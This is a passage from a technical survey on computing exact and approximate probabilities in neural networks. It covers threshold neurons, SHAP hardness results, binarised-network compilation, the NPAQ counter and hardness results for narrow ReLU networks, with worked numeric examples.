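| Weight 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

An input that is off leaves the total unchanged, and one that is on adds its weight. Each new row is therefore the sum of the old row and a copy of it shifted right by the new input's weight. In the last row, 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7 of the 16 settings reach at least 5, so the neuron is on with probability 7/16.

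The method also works for conditional probabilities. If the input with weight 3 is on, the other three must contribute at least 2 for the neuron to turn on, which they do in 6 of their 8 settings. The neuron is therefore on with probability 6/8 given that this input is on, and the input is on with probability 6/7 given that the neuron is on. If the inputs are not fair, we carry probabilities instead of counts from row to row.

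In the moral graph, the running totals are extra variables arranged in a chain. Each depends only on the previous total and one input, so the treewidth is 2 however many inputs there are. But a total can take many values. If the weights are whole numbers whose absolute values add up to W, there are at most W + 1 possible totals, and the calculation takes about n × (W + 1) steps.

For a neuron with 784 on/off inputs and 8-bit whole-number weights between −127 and 127, this is at most 78 million steps. A processor that does a billion steps per second would finish in less than a tenth of a second, although the neuron's full table would have 2^785 entries. With 16-bit weights, the time rises to about 20 seconds. With 32-bit whole-number weights, there could be 1.7 trillion different totals, and one row would take more than 13 TB at 8 bytes per entry.

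The inputs also have to be independent, or have a dependence simple enough to track alongside the total. Neurons after the first layer rarely meet this condition, because their inputs are neurons that share inputs. In the running example, h1, h2 and h3 are on with probabilities 1/2, 1/2 and 3/4. Treating them as independent would give a probability of 3/16 that all three are on, but the correct value is 5/16.

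### Why large weights make one neuron hard

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that no such shortcut works for arbitrary weights unless #P-hard problems have efficient algorithms. They showed that computing the expected output of a logistic regression model is #P-hard even if the inputs are independent fair coin flips. Such a model is a network of one neuron with the sigmoid activation σ, so the problem is also #P-hard for networks with sigmoid activations.

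The proof starts from a counting problem called number partitioning. We have n whole numbers that add up to 2c, and want to know how many subsets add up to exactly c. Call this count N. The neuron gets one input per number, and its output is

σ(m × (total − c − 1/2)),

where "total" is the sum of the numbers whose inputs are on and m is a large constant. The output is close to 1 if the total is at least c + 1 and close to 0 if it is at most c.

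Now pair each subset with its complement, the numbers it leaves out. The two totals add up to 2c. If one of them is c, so is the other, and both outputs are close to 0. Otherwise exactly one of the totals is above c, and the two outputs add up to about 1. The expected output is therefore about (2^n − N)/2^(n+1), and solving for N gives

N ≈ 2^n − 2^(n+1) × (expected output).

The constant m must be large enough that each pair's outputs sum to within 1/2^(n+3) of 0 or 1. N is then the only whole number consistent with the expected output. A value of m proportional to n is enough, so the construction is efficient. Anyone who could compute the expected output quickly could therefore count the balanced subsets quickly.

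For example, the neuron with weights 3, 2, 2 and 1 has a total weight of 8, so c = 4 and the neuron is on exactly when its weighted sum is at least 5. Its probability of being on is 7/16, so the formula gives N = 16 − 32 × 7/16 = 2. The two balanced subsets are {3, 1} and {2, 2}. A hard threshold introduces no approximation error, so the on/off version of the neuron is just as difficult.

The theorem is compatible with the running-total method because the hard cases need very large weights. Each extra binary digit in the weights roughly doubles the number of possible totals, so that number can grow exponentially with the number of digits. If the number of digits is fixed and only the number of inputs grows, the method takes polynomial time. The hardness theorem is therefore no practical obstacle for a single neuron with 8-bit weights and independent inputs.

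The threshold or sigmoid makes the problem hard. Van den Broeck and colleagues point out that the expected value of a linear function is easy to compute by replacing each input with its average. For the example neuron, the average weighted sum is 3/2 + 2/2 + 2/2 + 1/2 = 4. This is below the threshold, but the neuron is still on for 7 of the 16 settings, a count we cannot compute from the average alone.

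Their main subject is SHAP, a method for scoring how much each input influenced a prediction. A SHAP score measures how much the expected output changes when we learn an input's value, averaged over all the orders in which we could learn the inputs. With independent inputs, they prove that computing the scores is as hard as computing the expected output, up to polynomial factors. But if the input distribution is a finite dataset, computing the scores is #P-hard even though one pass over the data gives the expected output. A hardness result for SHAP therefore doesn't always mean that a single conditional probability is hard to compute.

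SHAP scores for neurons with small weights can be computed in polynomial time if the inputs are independent. The rows of running totals for such a neuron form an ordered binary decision diagram, a flow chart that reads the inputs in a fixed order and ends in "on" or "off". Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021) proved this result for all such diagrams, and for a more general class of logical circuits, in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*. Other researchers have compiled whole binarised networks into circuits of this class.

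### Several neurons at once

Checking two neurons that share inputs requires tracking both running totals together. Tracking them separately would give the probability that each neuron is on, but not the probability that both are on. For m neurons with the same inputs, the state is a list of m totals, and the number of possible states can be as large as the product of the number of possible totals for each neuron.

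With 784 on/off inputs and weights of only +1 or −1, each neuron has 785 possible totals.

| Neurons checked together | States, at most | Memory at 8 bytes per state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 785 | 6 KB |
| 2 | 616,225 | 5 MB |
| 3 | 484 million | 4 GB |
| 4 | 380 billion | 3 TB |
| 100 | about 10^289 | |

Checks on two or three neurons are practical on an ordinary computer, but a check on the whole layer of 100 is not. Its bound of 10^289 exceeds the number of possible inputs, 10^236, so listing every input would be better, though also impossible in practice.

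Small weights do not make a layer easy in the worst case either. The condition "x1 or not x2 or x3" can be computed by a neuron with weights 1, −1 and 1 that is on when the sum is at least 0. A 3SAT formula is a list of such conditions, so one layer can have a neuron for each condition, and a neuron in the next layer can be on exactly when all of them are. Computing the probability that this last neuron is on means counting the settings that satisfy the formula, which is #P-hard even though every weight is 1, 0 or −1.

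Some regularities in the weights reduce the number of states. Two neurons with identical weights can share one total, even if their thresholds differ. More generally, if the weights of all m neurons are combinations of r lists of small whole numbers, r totals determine every neuron's value. The weights have to fit this pattern exactly, because a small discrepancy can change a neuron's value when its sum is close to the threshold.

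Local wiring also helps. Once we have read a neuron's last input, we can replace its total with a single on/off value. If the inputs are in a row and each neuron reads three adjacent ones, we never need more than three totals at a time.

### Noisy-or and threshold tables

Bayesian network researchers had already found ways to break up large tables with a regular structure. The best-known example is the noisy-or table, which QMR-DT uses for its findings. A finding is absent only if every disease present independently fails to cause it, and the probability of that is a product with one term per disease. So we can account for a negative finding one disease at a time, without building a joint table over all its causes.

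The probability of a positive finding is 1 minus that product, which makes two product terms. With k positive findings, multiplying out gives 2^k terms, so Quickscore is too slow when k is large. *Multiplicative Factorization of Noisy-Max* keeps the terms apart with an auxiliary variable for each finding, so variable elimination can combine them in any order.

A threshold table can also be a sum of products, but it usually needs more terms. Let s be the number of inputs that are on among x1, x2 and x3. Neuron h1 is on when s is at least 2, and its value is exactly

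−1/3 + (1/4) × 2^s + (1/12) × (−2)^s.

For s = 0, 1, 2 and 3 this gives 0, 0, 1 and 1. Each power is a product with one factor per input, such as 2^s = 2^(x1) × 2^(x2) × 2^(x3). With fair inputs, the average of 2^s is (3/2)³ and that of (−2)^s is (−1/2)³, so the probability that h1 is on is −1/3 + 27/32 − 1/96 = 1/2, which matches the truth table. For h1 and h2 together, the 3 × 3 = 9 terms add up to 3/8. In general, a neuron with W + 1 possible totals needs at most W + 1 terms.

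These sums need very little memory if the inputs are independent, because we can compute and add the terms one at a time. But the number of terms still multiplies from neuron to neuron, as the number of running totals does. Some terms are negative and can be much larger in magnitude than the final answer, so a computer may have to carry many extra digits to get that answer right.

In the moral graph, the decomposition replaces the lines among a neuron's inputs with lines from each input to one auxiliary variable. For the 784 inputs and 100 hidden neurons of the digit classifier, this reduces the treewidth of that part of the network from 883 to 100. But with weights of +1 and −1, each auxiliary variable may need 785 values. Eliminating the inputs first then creates a table with up to 785^100 entries, one for each combination of running totals. Eliminating the auxiliary variables first creates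 a table with 2^784 entries, one for each possible input.

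## When are exact checks feasible on networks with binary neurons?

In a binarised network, every weight is +1 or −1 and every neuron is on or off. The on/off values keep every table finite, and weights of equal size keep each neuron's running total small. Much of the work on exact checks of whole networks therefore uses binarised networks, or similar networks with on/off neurons and real-valued weights.

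### Neurons that count

An input to a binarised neuron agrees with its weight if the input is on and the weight is +1, or if the input is off and the weight is −1. The neuron is on exactly when at least R of its inputs agree with their weights, where the whole number R is the neuron's threshold.

Trained binarised networks also contain real numbers, such as biases and the constants of batch normalisation, a step that shifts and rescales each weighted sum. These only affect the value of R. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications*, work through a neuron with three inputs, each coded as −1 or 1. All its weights are +1, and it is on when

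0.8 × (x1 + x2 + x3 − 2 + 0.37) + 2 ≥ 0,

which means that the sum of the inputs is at least −0.87. The sum can only be −3, −1, 1 or 3, so the neuron is on when at least two inputs are on. This is the rule for h1 in the running example, with R = 2. The other neurons there have the same form, with R = 2 for h2, 1 for h3 and 3 for y, although they skip some of the inputs.

A small rounding error in the constants rarely changes R, and the rest of the computation is counting, so an exact result about the idealised network will usually also hold for the program that runs it. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives this freedom from floating-point problems as one reason to study such networks.

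### From SHAP scores to probabilities

The most detailed analysis of when exact computation is feasible on binarised networks is about SHAP scores. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) examines how the time to compute these scores depends on a network's depth, layer width and thresholds.

If the inputs are independent and the output y is on or off, each expected output used to compute a SHAP score is a conditional probability, P(y on given the fixed inputs). The unconditional probability P(y on) is the network's average output, which equals its output on the chosen input minus the sum of all the inputs' scores. In the running example, y is on exactly when at least three of the four inputs are on. For the input 1, 1, 1, 1, the scores add up to 1 − 5/16 = 11/16, and each is 11/64 by symmetry.

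This version of SHAP draws the free inputs without regard to the fixed ones, so its expected outputs are no longer conditional probabilities if the inputs depend on one another. The method Marzouk and colleagues use can still compute conditional probabilities in that case.

### Turning a network into a chain of tables

A tensor is a table of numbers with any number of indices, so every factor is a tensor. A tensor train is a chain of tensors, one per input, where each tensor has one index for its input and one for each link to a neighbouring tensor. Multiplying neighbouring tensors and summing over their shared link is variable elimination along a chain, which is fast if each link has few possible values. Marzouk and colleagues prove that computing SHAP scores is #P-hard for tensor networks of arbitrary shape.

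They convert a binarised network into a chain as follows.

1. For each neuron in the first hidden layer, keep a counter of the inputs read so far that agree with their weights. Stop counting at R, since the neuron is then certain to be on.
2. Run the counters of all the neurons in the layer together. The link between two inputs carries one combined state, a list of all the counts.
3. After the last input, read off which neurons in the layer are on.
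4. Look up the output for that pattern in a table, built by running the rest of the network once for every pattern of the first hidden layer.

Each counter is the running total described earlier, capped at R. In the running example, the caps are 2, 2 and 1, so there are at most 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combined states. Only nine occur after all four inputs, and they give six hidden-layer patterns.

| h1, h2, h3 | Number of inputs | y |
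|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 1 |

The last row gives P(y on) = 5/16, as in the truth table.

A layer with W neurons and thresholds of at most R has at most (R + 1)^W combined states. Marzouk and colleagues report that the conversion takes time R^W times a polynomial in the depth, the number of inputs and the number of values per input. W does not include the input layer, so a network with many inputs, and therefore a large treewidth, can still have a small W.

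| Largest threshold R | Layer width W | Combined states, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 million |
| 5 | 10 | 60 million |
| 392 | 3 | 61 million |
| 5 | 100 | about 10^78 |
| 392 | 100 | about 10^259 |

The running total for a neuron with 784 inputs never needs a cap above 392. If the neuron's threshold is higher, we can count the inputs that disagree instead and turn the neuron off when there are too many. For three such neurons, this cap reduces the number of combinations of running totals from 484 million to at most 61 million. For a layer of 100, the upper bound is still far above the 10^236 possible inputs.

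The inputs can depend on each other if their distribution is also a chain, such as a Markov chain, where each input depends on the one before, or a hidden Markov chain. A hidden chain with ten states multiplies the number of combined states by at most ten. To compute a true conditional probability, we fix the observed inputs in both the network's chain and the distribution's chain, multiply the two chains, and divide by the probability of the observations.

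Marzouk and colleagues also show that many processors can share the work. The processors multiply neighbouring tables in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on, so a chain of 784 inputs takes ten rounds. This shortens the running time but doesn't make the tables smaller.

### Depth, layer width and threshold

Marzouk and colleagues derive three results about SHAP scores, which hold for independent inputs, for a finite dataset and for distributions in chain form.

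- **Fixed depth.** The problem remains hard, even with one hidden layer.
- **Fixed layer width.** The problem takes polynomial time for each fixed W, but the power of the polynomial can grow with W.
- **Fixed layer width and threshold.** The problem is fixed-parameter tractable in W and R together, so the power no longer depends on either.

If the layer width W is small but R is not fixed, the thresholds can be as large as half the number of inputs. Doubling the number of inputs then multiplies the number of combined states by about 8 for W = 3 and by about 1,000 for W = 10. If R is also fixed, the number of states does not depend on the number of inputs, and doubling the inputs roughly doubles the work of running the counters.

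Small thresholds are less useful when a neuron has many inputs, because its output can be almost constant. With 100 independent fair inputs and R = 5, for example, a neuron is off with probability of about 3 in 10^24. A neuron with a small threshold carries much information only if it has few inputs or if the input distribution makes agreement rare. Marzouk and colleagues accordingly treat R as a measure of sparsity. They also cite Jia and Rinard, who found that keeping thresholds small during training made formal verification faster.

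When each neuron reads few inputs, the chain can have far fewer states than the truth table has rows. For example, ten neurons that each read nine inputs depend on up to 90 inputs in total. If their thresholds are at most 5, the chain has at most about 60 million combined states, while the truth table could have 2^90 rows, or about 10^27.

### A logical formula as a network with one hidden layer

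The hardness result for fixed depth reuses the earlier translation of 3SAT into a network, with one hidden neuron for each of the formula's m conditions. In the version by Marzouk and colleagues, inputs and hidden neurons take the values 1 for true and −1 for false. Each hidden neuron has a bias of 3/2, and the output neuron has weights of +1 and a bias of −(m − 1/2).

If a condition fails, each of its three inputs contributes −1, and the hidden neuron's total is −3 + 3/2 = −3/2, so the neuron is off. If exactly one part of the condition is true, the total is 1 − 2 + 3/2 = 1/2, so the neuron is on. When every hidden neuron is on, the output neuron's total is m − m + 1/2 = 1/2. Turning off any hidden neuron lowers that total by 2, so the output is on only if the whole formula is true.

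For example, the formula "(x1 or not x2 or x3) and (not x1 or x2 or x4)" needs two hidden neurons. The first condition fails for 2 of the 16 settings and the second for 2 others, so P(y on) = 12/16. Baluta and colleagues had already used their own encoding to prove that counting on binarised networks is #P-hard.

All the hidden neurons in this construction have a threshold of 1, so the difficulty comes entirely from the layer width, which equals the number of conditions.

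The translation leaves out most of the possible connections, whereas a strictly binarised layer gives every connection a weight of +1 or −1. Conditional probabilities are still hard to compute under this restriction, because we can supply each variable twice and let A be the event that the two copies of every variable are equal. For each condition, we give the two copies of a variable the same weight if the condition uses it, and opposite weights, which cancel, if it does not. We also double the bias to 3. P(y on given A) is then the fraction of settings that satisfy the formula.

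### Circuits that give probabilities in one pass

Another approach, knowledge compilation, rewrites the network's function as a logical circuit from which we can compute probabilities easily. Building the circuit may take a long time, but we can then use the same circuit for many queries.

The circuit consists of "and" and "or" gates over the inputs and their negations. We can work from the bottom up to compute the probability that it outputs true if the inputs are independent and the circuit has two properties.

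- **Decomposability.** The parts that feed an "and" gate share no variables, so they are independent and we can multiply their probabilities.
- **Determinism.** No two parts that feed an "or" gate are ever true together, so we can add their probabilities.

Neuron h1 is on when at least two of x1, x2 and x3 are on. One circuit for it is

(x1 and (x2 or (not x2 and x3))) or (not x1 and x2 and x3).

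With fair inputs, "not x2 and x3" has probability 1/4, the inner "or" 3/4, the left half of the circuit 3/8, and the right half 1/8. The two halves add up to 1/2. To condition on x1 being on, we set its probability to 1 and repeat the pass, which gives 3/4.

The shorter formula "(x1 and x2) or (x1 and x3) or (x2 and x3)" describes the same neuron but is not deterministic, because all three parts are true when every input is on. Adding their probabilities would give 3/4 instead of 1/2. The formula "(x1 or x2) and (x1 or x3)" is not decomposable, because both parts contain x1. Multiplying their probabilities would give 9/16 instead of 5/8. Arenas and colleagues prove that computing SHAP scores becomes #P-hard if we drop either property.

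To count settings instead of computing probabilities, the parts that feed an "or" gate should also mention the same variables, a property called smoothness. Otherwise we have to double a part's count for each variable it leaves out. We can make a circuit smooth by joining "v or not v" to any part that lacks the variable v.

Ordered binary decision diagrams always have both main properties, because each node tests one variable, which cannot be on and off at once, and no path tests a variable twice. Sentential decision diagrams (SDDs) are more general circuits that branch on conditions over groups of variables. For some functions, they are exponentially smaller than ordered binary decision diagrams.

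Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, compile each neuron into a decision diagram and then connect the diagrams following the network's wiring. The resulting circuit is correct but usually not decomposable, because different neurons share inputs. They therefore build an SDD for each gate's output, working up from the inputs. Combining two SDDs with s and t nodes takes time proportional to s × t, but a long series of combinations can take exponential time.

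### Compiled networks

Shi and colleagues tried this on small image classifiers that tell two handwritten digits apart in images of 16 by 16 black-or-white pixels. The network applies a 3 by 3 filter to give a 7 by 7 grid, then a 2 by 2 filter to give a 3 by 3 grid, and ends with one output neuron. This description implies a single filter per layer, which would make 49 + 9 + 1 = 59 neurons. They trained the networks with sigmoid activations and then replaced these with step functions, so the neurons are binary but the weights are real numbers.

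In *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers*, Bertossi and León (2023) compiled a binarised network that predicts whether house prices in a Californian district are above average. The network has 13 on/off inputs, one hidden layer of 13 neurons and one output.

| Network | Inputs | Neurons | Nodes in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, 0 or 1 | 256 | 59 | 5,900 |
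| Shi and colleagues, 1 or 2, first network | 256 | 59 | 1,298 |
| Shi and colleagues, 1 or 2, second network | 256 | 59 | 203 |
| Bertossi and León | 13 | 14 | 18,671 |

The network with the fewest inputs has the largest circuit. Each of its hidden neurons is connected to every input, whereas each second-layer neuron in the image networks depends on only a 5 by 5 patch of pixels, and neighbouring patches overlap in only one row or column.

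Bertossi and León took 1.3 hours to write their network as a logical formula with 2,391 clauses over the 13 inputs. The formula's graph has treewidth 12, the highest possible for 13 variables. Turning the formula into the final circuit took 0.83 seconds. Computing SHAP scores for 100 housing districts took 4.2 minutes with the circuit, compared with 7.7 hours when they applied the definition of the scores directly to the network.

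However, this network has only 2^13 = 8,192 possible inputs, fewer than the nodes in its circuit, so we could answer any single question by running the network on every input. Even for SHAP, a careful calculation from the truth table finds all the expected outputs with about 50,000 additions per district. The experiment shows that each step of the compilation works, but it doesn't show that compilation can handle fully connected networks too large for enumeration.

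The image networks are better evidence, since nobody could list 2^256 images. From the circuit for a network that distinguishes 0 from 1 with 98.74% test accuracy, Shi and colleagues computed the exact probability that each pixel is white given that the network outputs 1, and found that pixels in the middle were somewhat more likely to be white. They also found three pixels that, when all are white, make the network output 0 for every setting of the other 253, so the conditional probability of 0 is exactly 1. By choosing suitable values for the other pixels, they produced an image that looks like a 1 but that the network classifies as a 0.

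These checks treat every pixel as an independent fair coin flip, so nearly all the images are noise. The results can differ considerably from those for real images. For the larger of the two circuits for the digits 1 and 2, Shi and colleagues found that changing the network's answer takes an average of 11.77 pixel flips over all possible images, but only 4.47 for test images.

Shi and colleagues also compiled single neurons with 256 inputs after rounding the weights to a fixed number of digits. With two digits, the neurons were still 98.6% accurate at distinguishing 0 from 1. The diagrams grew exponentially with the number of digits, and at five digits all ten attempts ran out of memory.

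Researchers have continued to develop compilation methods in the several years since these results. *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023) builds decision diagrams for threshold neurons and applies them to network verification. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) cites BDD4BNN, a 2021 framework by Zhang and colleagues that uses decision diagrams to answer quantitative questions about binarised networks.

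### Approximate counting with NPAQ

Baluta and colleagues gave up exactness to handle larger networks. Their tool, NPAQ, translates a binarised network and a property of its inputs and outputs into a logical formula and estimates how many inputs satisfy it. Dividing that estimate by the number of possible inputs gives the approximate probability that the property holds for an input drawn uniformly at random.

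The counter adds random conditions of the form "an odd number of these variables are on". Each condition removes about half of the solutions. When few enough are left, a logic solver lists them, and the counter multiplies their number by 2 for each condition added. For example, if 37 solutions remain after 20 conditions, the estimate is 37 × 2^20, or about 39 million.

The translation adds helper variables, and some can take either value without affecting the network. In one of the paper's examples, only one input setting satisfies a condition, but the translated condition has two solutions. NPAQ avoids this double counting by counting only distinct settings of the original variables.

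The user chooses an error tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. The estimate is then within a factor of 1 + ε of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ. Baluta and colleagues mostly used ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, so their estimates were within a factor of 1.8 with probability at least 80%. For three questions about a network that predicts incomes, reducing ε to 0.1 increased the running time from under half an hour to between 3 and 9 hours.

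The evaluation of NPAQ covered 84 trained networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters. NPAQ answered 97.1% of 1,056 questions within 24 hours each. Of the 31 failures, 27 were on the largest architecture, which had hidden layers of 200, 100 and 100 neurons.

Most of these questions did not need approximate counting. Answering 960 of them meant counting the misclassified images among those that differ from a given 100-pixel image in at most five pixels, or in some exact number up to five. There are at most about 75 million such images per question. At a billion weight operations per second, running even the largest network on all of them would take roughly an hour and give the exact count. The other 96 questions cover 2^66 or 2^96 inputs, too many to list, and NPAQ answered 94.8% of them in the time allowed.

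Some of those questions are conditional probabilities. A trojan attack trains a network to give a chosen answer whenever an image contains a certain pattern, so its success rate is P(chosen answer given pattern present). For one network with 100 hidden neurons, NPAQ estimated this rate at 5.76% over all possible images with the pattern, most of which are noise. On test images of digits with the pattern, the rate was 68.47%. The estimate is guaranteed to within a factor of 1.8, so the true value should lie between 3.2% and 10.4%, and estimation error is unlikely to explain the gap.

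Yang and colleagues describe the earlier solver-based methods as limited to "toy-sized" networks with hundreds of neurons and a few layers. One reason is that a formula for a few hundred neurons can have millions of variables and clauses. Their counter handles each neuron's threshold rule directly instead of translating it into clauses, and it produces a proof that a separate program can check. It gave fully certified answers to 86% of a set of robustness questions, compared with 4% for the best earlier method, and was 218 times faster. The certified counts are still approximate, with the same kind of guarantee as NPAQ's.

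### Conditioning on a hidden neuron

The experiments above condition on inputs or outputs, but claims about what a network has learned are often about hidden neurons. All three approaches can handle such claims with some changes.

The chain of tables needs the least work. Its final states show which neurons in the first hidden layer are on, so we can use the table of six patterns directly. Neuron h1 is on for 2 + 1 + 5 = 8 inputs, and y is on for 5 of them, so P(y on given h1 on) = 5/8. For a neuron in a later layer, we add its value to the lookup table, which is filled in by forward passes that already compute that value. The same works for a feature read off from several neurons, and the number of states in the chain stays the same. Marzouk and colleagues also describe a version that merges the layers from the output downwards. Because it sums out the hidden neurons, it would have to keep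 the relevant neuron as an extra index.

A compiled circuit for the output contains only input variables, so we cannot set a hidden neuron to "on" in it. But the method of Shi and colleagues builds an SDD for every hidden neuron before it reaches the output. If we keep the SDD for neuron h, we can combine it with the output's SDD through one extra "and" operation, which takes time at most proportional to the product of their sizes. Dividing the probability of the combined circuit by the probability of h gives P(y on given h on). An event that involves many hidden neurons needs many such operations, and the circuit can grow exponentially.

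We could also keep the hidden neurons as variables in the formula before compiling it. Bertossi and León avoided these extra variables because their SHAP algorithm needs a circuit over the inputs alone, and removing the variables afterwards could destroy determinism. We don't need to remove them to compute a conditional probability. The inputs determine every hidden neuron, so each input setting still counts once, and we condition on h by keeping only the settings where h is on. But the compiler must then handle a larger graph, whose treewidth may be higher or lower than that of the formula over the inputs.

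NPAQ's formulas already contain a variable for every hidden neuron. Baluta and colleagues define properties over inputs and outputs only, but the condition "h is on" could be added without counting any input twice, because the inputs determine h. However, conditioning on a hidden neuron can make the result less accurate. When A is a pattern in the input, we usually know how many inputs contain it, so only the count for "A and B" is an estimate. When A is "h is on", both counts are estimates, and their errors can compound. With ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2 for each count, the estimated ratio is within a factor of 1.8² = 3.24 of the true ratio with probability at least 60%. A true conditional probability of 0.2 could then come out anywhere from 0.06 to 0.65. With ε = 0.1, the range would narrow to between 0.17 and 0.24, but each count would take much longer.

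## How far do exact methods reach on networks with real-valued neurons?

Variable elimination takes about n × d^(w+1) operations, where d is the number of values each variable can take. With on/off neurons, d is 2, so the induced width w determines whether the method is practical. But most networks compute with real numbers, which computers usually store in 8, 16 or 32 bits. A variable with b bits has up to 2^b values, so the largest product table has up to 2^(b(w+1)) entries.

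| Bits per value | Entries at treewidth 1 | Entries at treewidth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 64 |
| 8 | 65,536 | about 3 × 10^14 |
| 16 | 4.3 billion | about 8 × 10^28 |
| 32 | about 2 × 10^19 | about 6 × 10^57 |

When each variable has 32 bits, a small treewidth is no longer enough to make an exact check feasible. Even a chain of variables, which has treewidth 1, requires too much computation.

If the values are true real numbers, a factor is a function instead of a table, and eliminating a variable means integrating over it. The result is useful only if its formula stays short. Suppose x1, x2 and x3 are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and a neuron computes x1 + 2x2 + 4x3. The probability density of this sum is piecewise polynomial, and its formula changes wherever the sum equals the total of some subset of the weights. These totals are the integers from 0 to 7, so the density has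 seven pieces. With n inputs there can be 2^n − 1 pieces, even though the chain of running totals still has treewidth 2.

### Hardness with three or four neurons per layer

The most common real-valued neuron is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies deep ReLU networks with a single input x between 0 and 1 and very few neurons per layer. The formula for fully connected networks gives a treewidth of 5 for layers of 3 neurons and 7 for layers of 4, at any depth.

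The problem is to decide whether some allowed input makes the output exactly 0. The answer depends on whether the input x can be any number from 0 to 1 or only one of 2^n special codes. In the table, NP-complete means both NP-hard and in NP, and #P-complete is the equivalent for counting problems.

| Layer width | x is one of the 2^n codes | x is any number from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
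| 2 | Open | Open |
| 3 | NP-complete; counting the zeros is #P-complete | Open |
| 4 | The same | NP-complete; counting is open |

The proof encodes a truth assignment for a 3SAT formula in the base-4 digits of x, using 1 for true and 3 for false, so "true, false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. Codes that start with 1 are below 1/2, and codes that start with 3 are at least 3/4. Because of this gap, the network can read the first digit with a continuous function that equals 1 up to x = 1/2, rises in a straight line to 3 at x = 3/4, and stays at 3. Binary digits would not work, because the first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 and a ReLU network can compute only continuous functions.

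Multiplying x by 4 and subtracting the first digit moves the other digits forward. The network then puts the digit it has read at the end, so x returns to its original value after n steps. A second number records whether each condition holds. For each condition, the network divides this number by 4 and adds 3/4, then subtracts the 3/4 when it first reads a digit that satisfies the condition. The number is 0 at the end only if every condition holds.

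The formula "(x1 or not x2) and (not x1 or x2)" has only two variables per condition to keep the example short. The codes 5/16, 7/16, 13/16 and 15/16 give the outputs 0, 3/4, 3/16 and 0. If the four codes are equally likely, the probability of output 0 is 2/4, the fraction of settings that satisfy the formula. Exact checks are therefore #P-hard at a layer width of 3 under this kind of input distribution. This is consistent with the cost formula for variable elimination, because a number with n base-4 digits needs 2n bits, so d grows exponentially with n while w stays at 5.

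To allow every x from 0 to 1, Bournez and colleagues add a piecewise linear function and apply it n times. It outputs 0 at the 2^n codes and at a few other points very close to shorter codes. A filter turns those shorter codes into full ones, and a fourth neuron per layer carries the function's output to the end. The final output is 0 for some x if the formula is satisfiable, and at least 1/2 for every x if it is not.

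This gap also implies a result about probabilities that is not in the paper. Suppose x is uniform between 0 and 1, and consider the event that the output is below 1/4. If the formula is satisfiable, the output is 0 at some point and, by continuity, below 1/4 on a short interval around it, so the event has positive probability. Otherwise the probability is zero. Deciding whether the probability is zero is therefore NP-hard with one uniform input and four neurons per layer.

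Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, reach the same layer width of 4 by a different route. They study networks with four inputs and four outputs, and ask whether any input in one box leads to an output in another. Deciding this is NP-complete for a single run of the network. They also feed the output back in as the next input, as a recurrent network does, so that every few rounds carry out one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Three of the four numbers hold the machine's tape, its state and some working space, and the fourth permanently marks any starting input found not to be a valid code.

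With no limit on the number of rounds, no algorithm can decide whether the network ever reaches the target box. With a limit T written in ordinary digits, the problem is NEXP-complete, so it provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. For smooth activations such as the sigmoid, a version of the single-run problem that tolerates small errors is still NP-complete at a layer width of 6.

These hard networks need extreme precision. For a formula with 5 variables and 10 conditions, the construction for all x from 0 to 1 has a parameter of about 10^−134. A one-input network that uses 32-bit numbers has only about a billion inputs between 0 and 1, so a computer could try them all. Like the earlier worst-case theorems, these results don't show that narrow networks in practical use are hard to check.

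### Adding up polytopes

Each on/off pattern of a ReLU network's neurons holds on a polytope, a region with flat sides, where the network's output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. If the inputs are uniformly distributed, the probability of an event about the output is a sum of polytope volumes.

An example network has two independent inputs, x1 and x2, each uniform between 0 and 1, and two neurons, u = ReLU(x1 − x2) and v = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). Its output is y = u + v − 1/2. The two diagonals of the unit square divide it into four triangles, one for each pattern of active and inactive neurons.

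| u | v | Area of the triangle | y in the triangle | Area where y > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 1/4 | −1/2 | 0 |
| on | off | 1/4 | x1 − x2 − 1/2 | 1/16 |
| off | on | 1/4 | x1 + x2 − 3/2 | 1/16 |
| on | on | 1/4 | 2x1 − 3/2 | 3/16 |

The last column sums to exactly 5/16, which is P(y > 0). Neuron u is on in half of the square, and in 4/16 of the square u is on and y is positive, so P(y > 0 given u on) is exactly (4/16)/(1/2) = 1/2.

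The number of inputs affects this method in two ways. With n inputs, m neurons in one hidden layer can create as many polytopes as there are ways to choose at most n of the m neurons. Each volume also gets harder to compute. For example, the part of the unit cube where w1x1 + ... + wnxn is at most c, with all weights positive, has volume

[sum over all subsets S of (−1)^|S| × max(0, c − w(S))^n] / (n! × w1 × ... × wn),

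where w(S) is the total weight of the inputs in S. For x1 + x2 ≤ 3/2 this is (9/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 + 0)/2 = 7/8. In general the formula has 2^n terms.

| Inputs | Polytopes from one layer of 50 neurons, at most | Terms in the volume formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,276 | 4 |
| 5 | 2.4 million | 32 |
| 10 | 13 billion | 1,024 |
| 50 | about 10^15 | about 10^15 |
| 784 | about 10^15 | about 10^236 |

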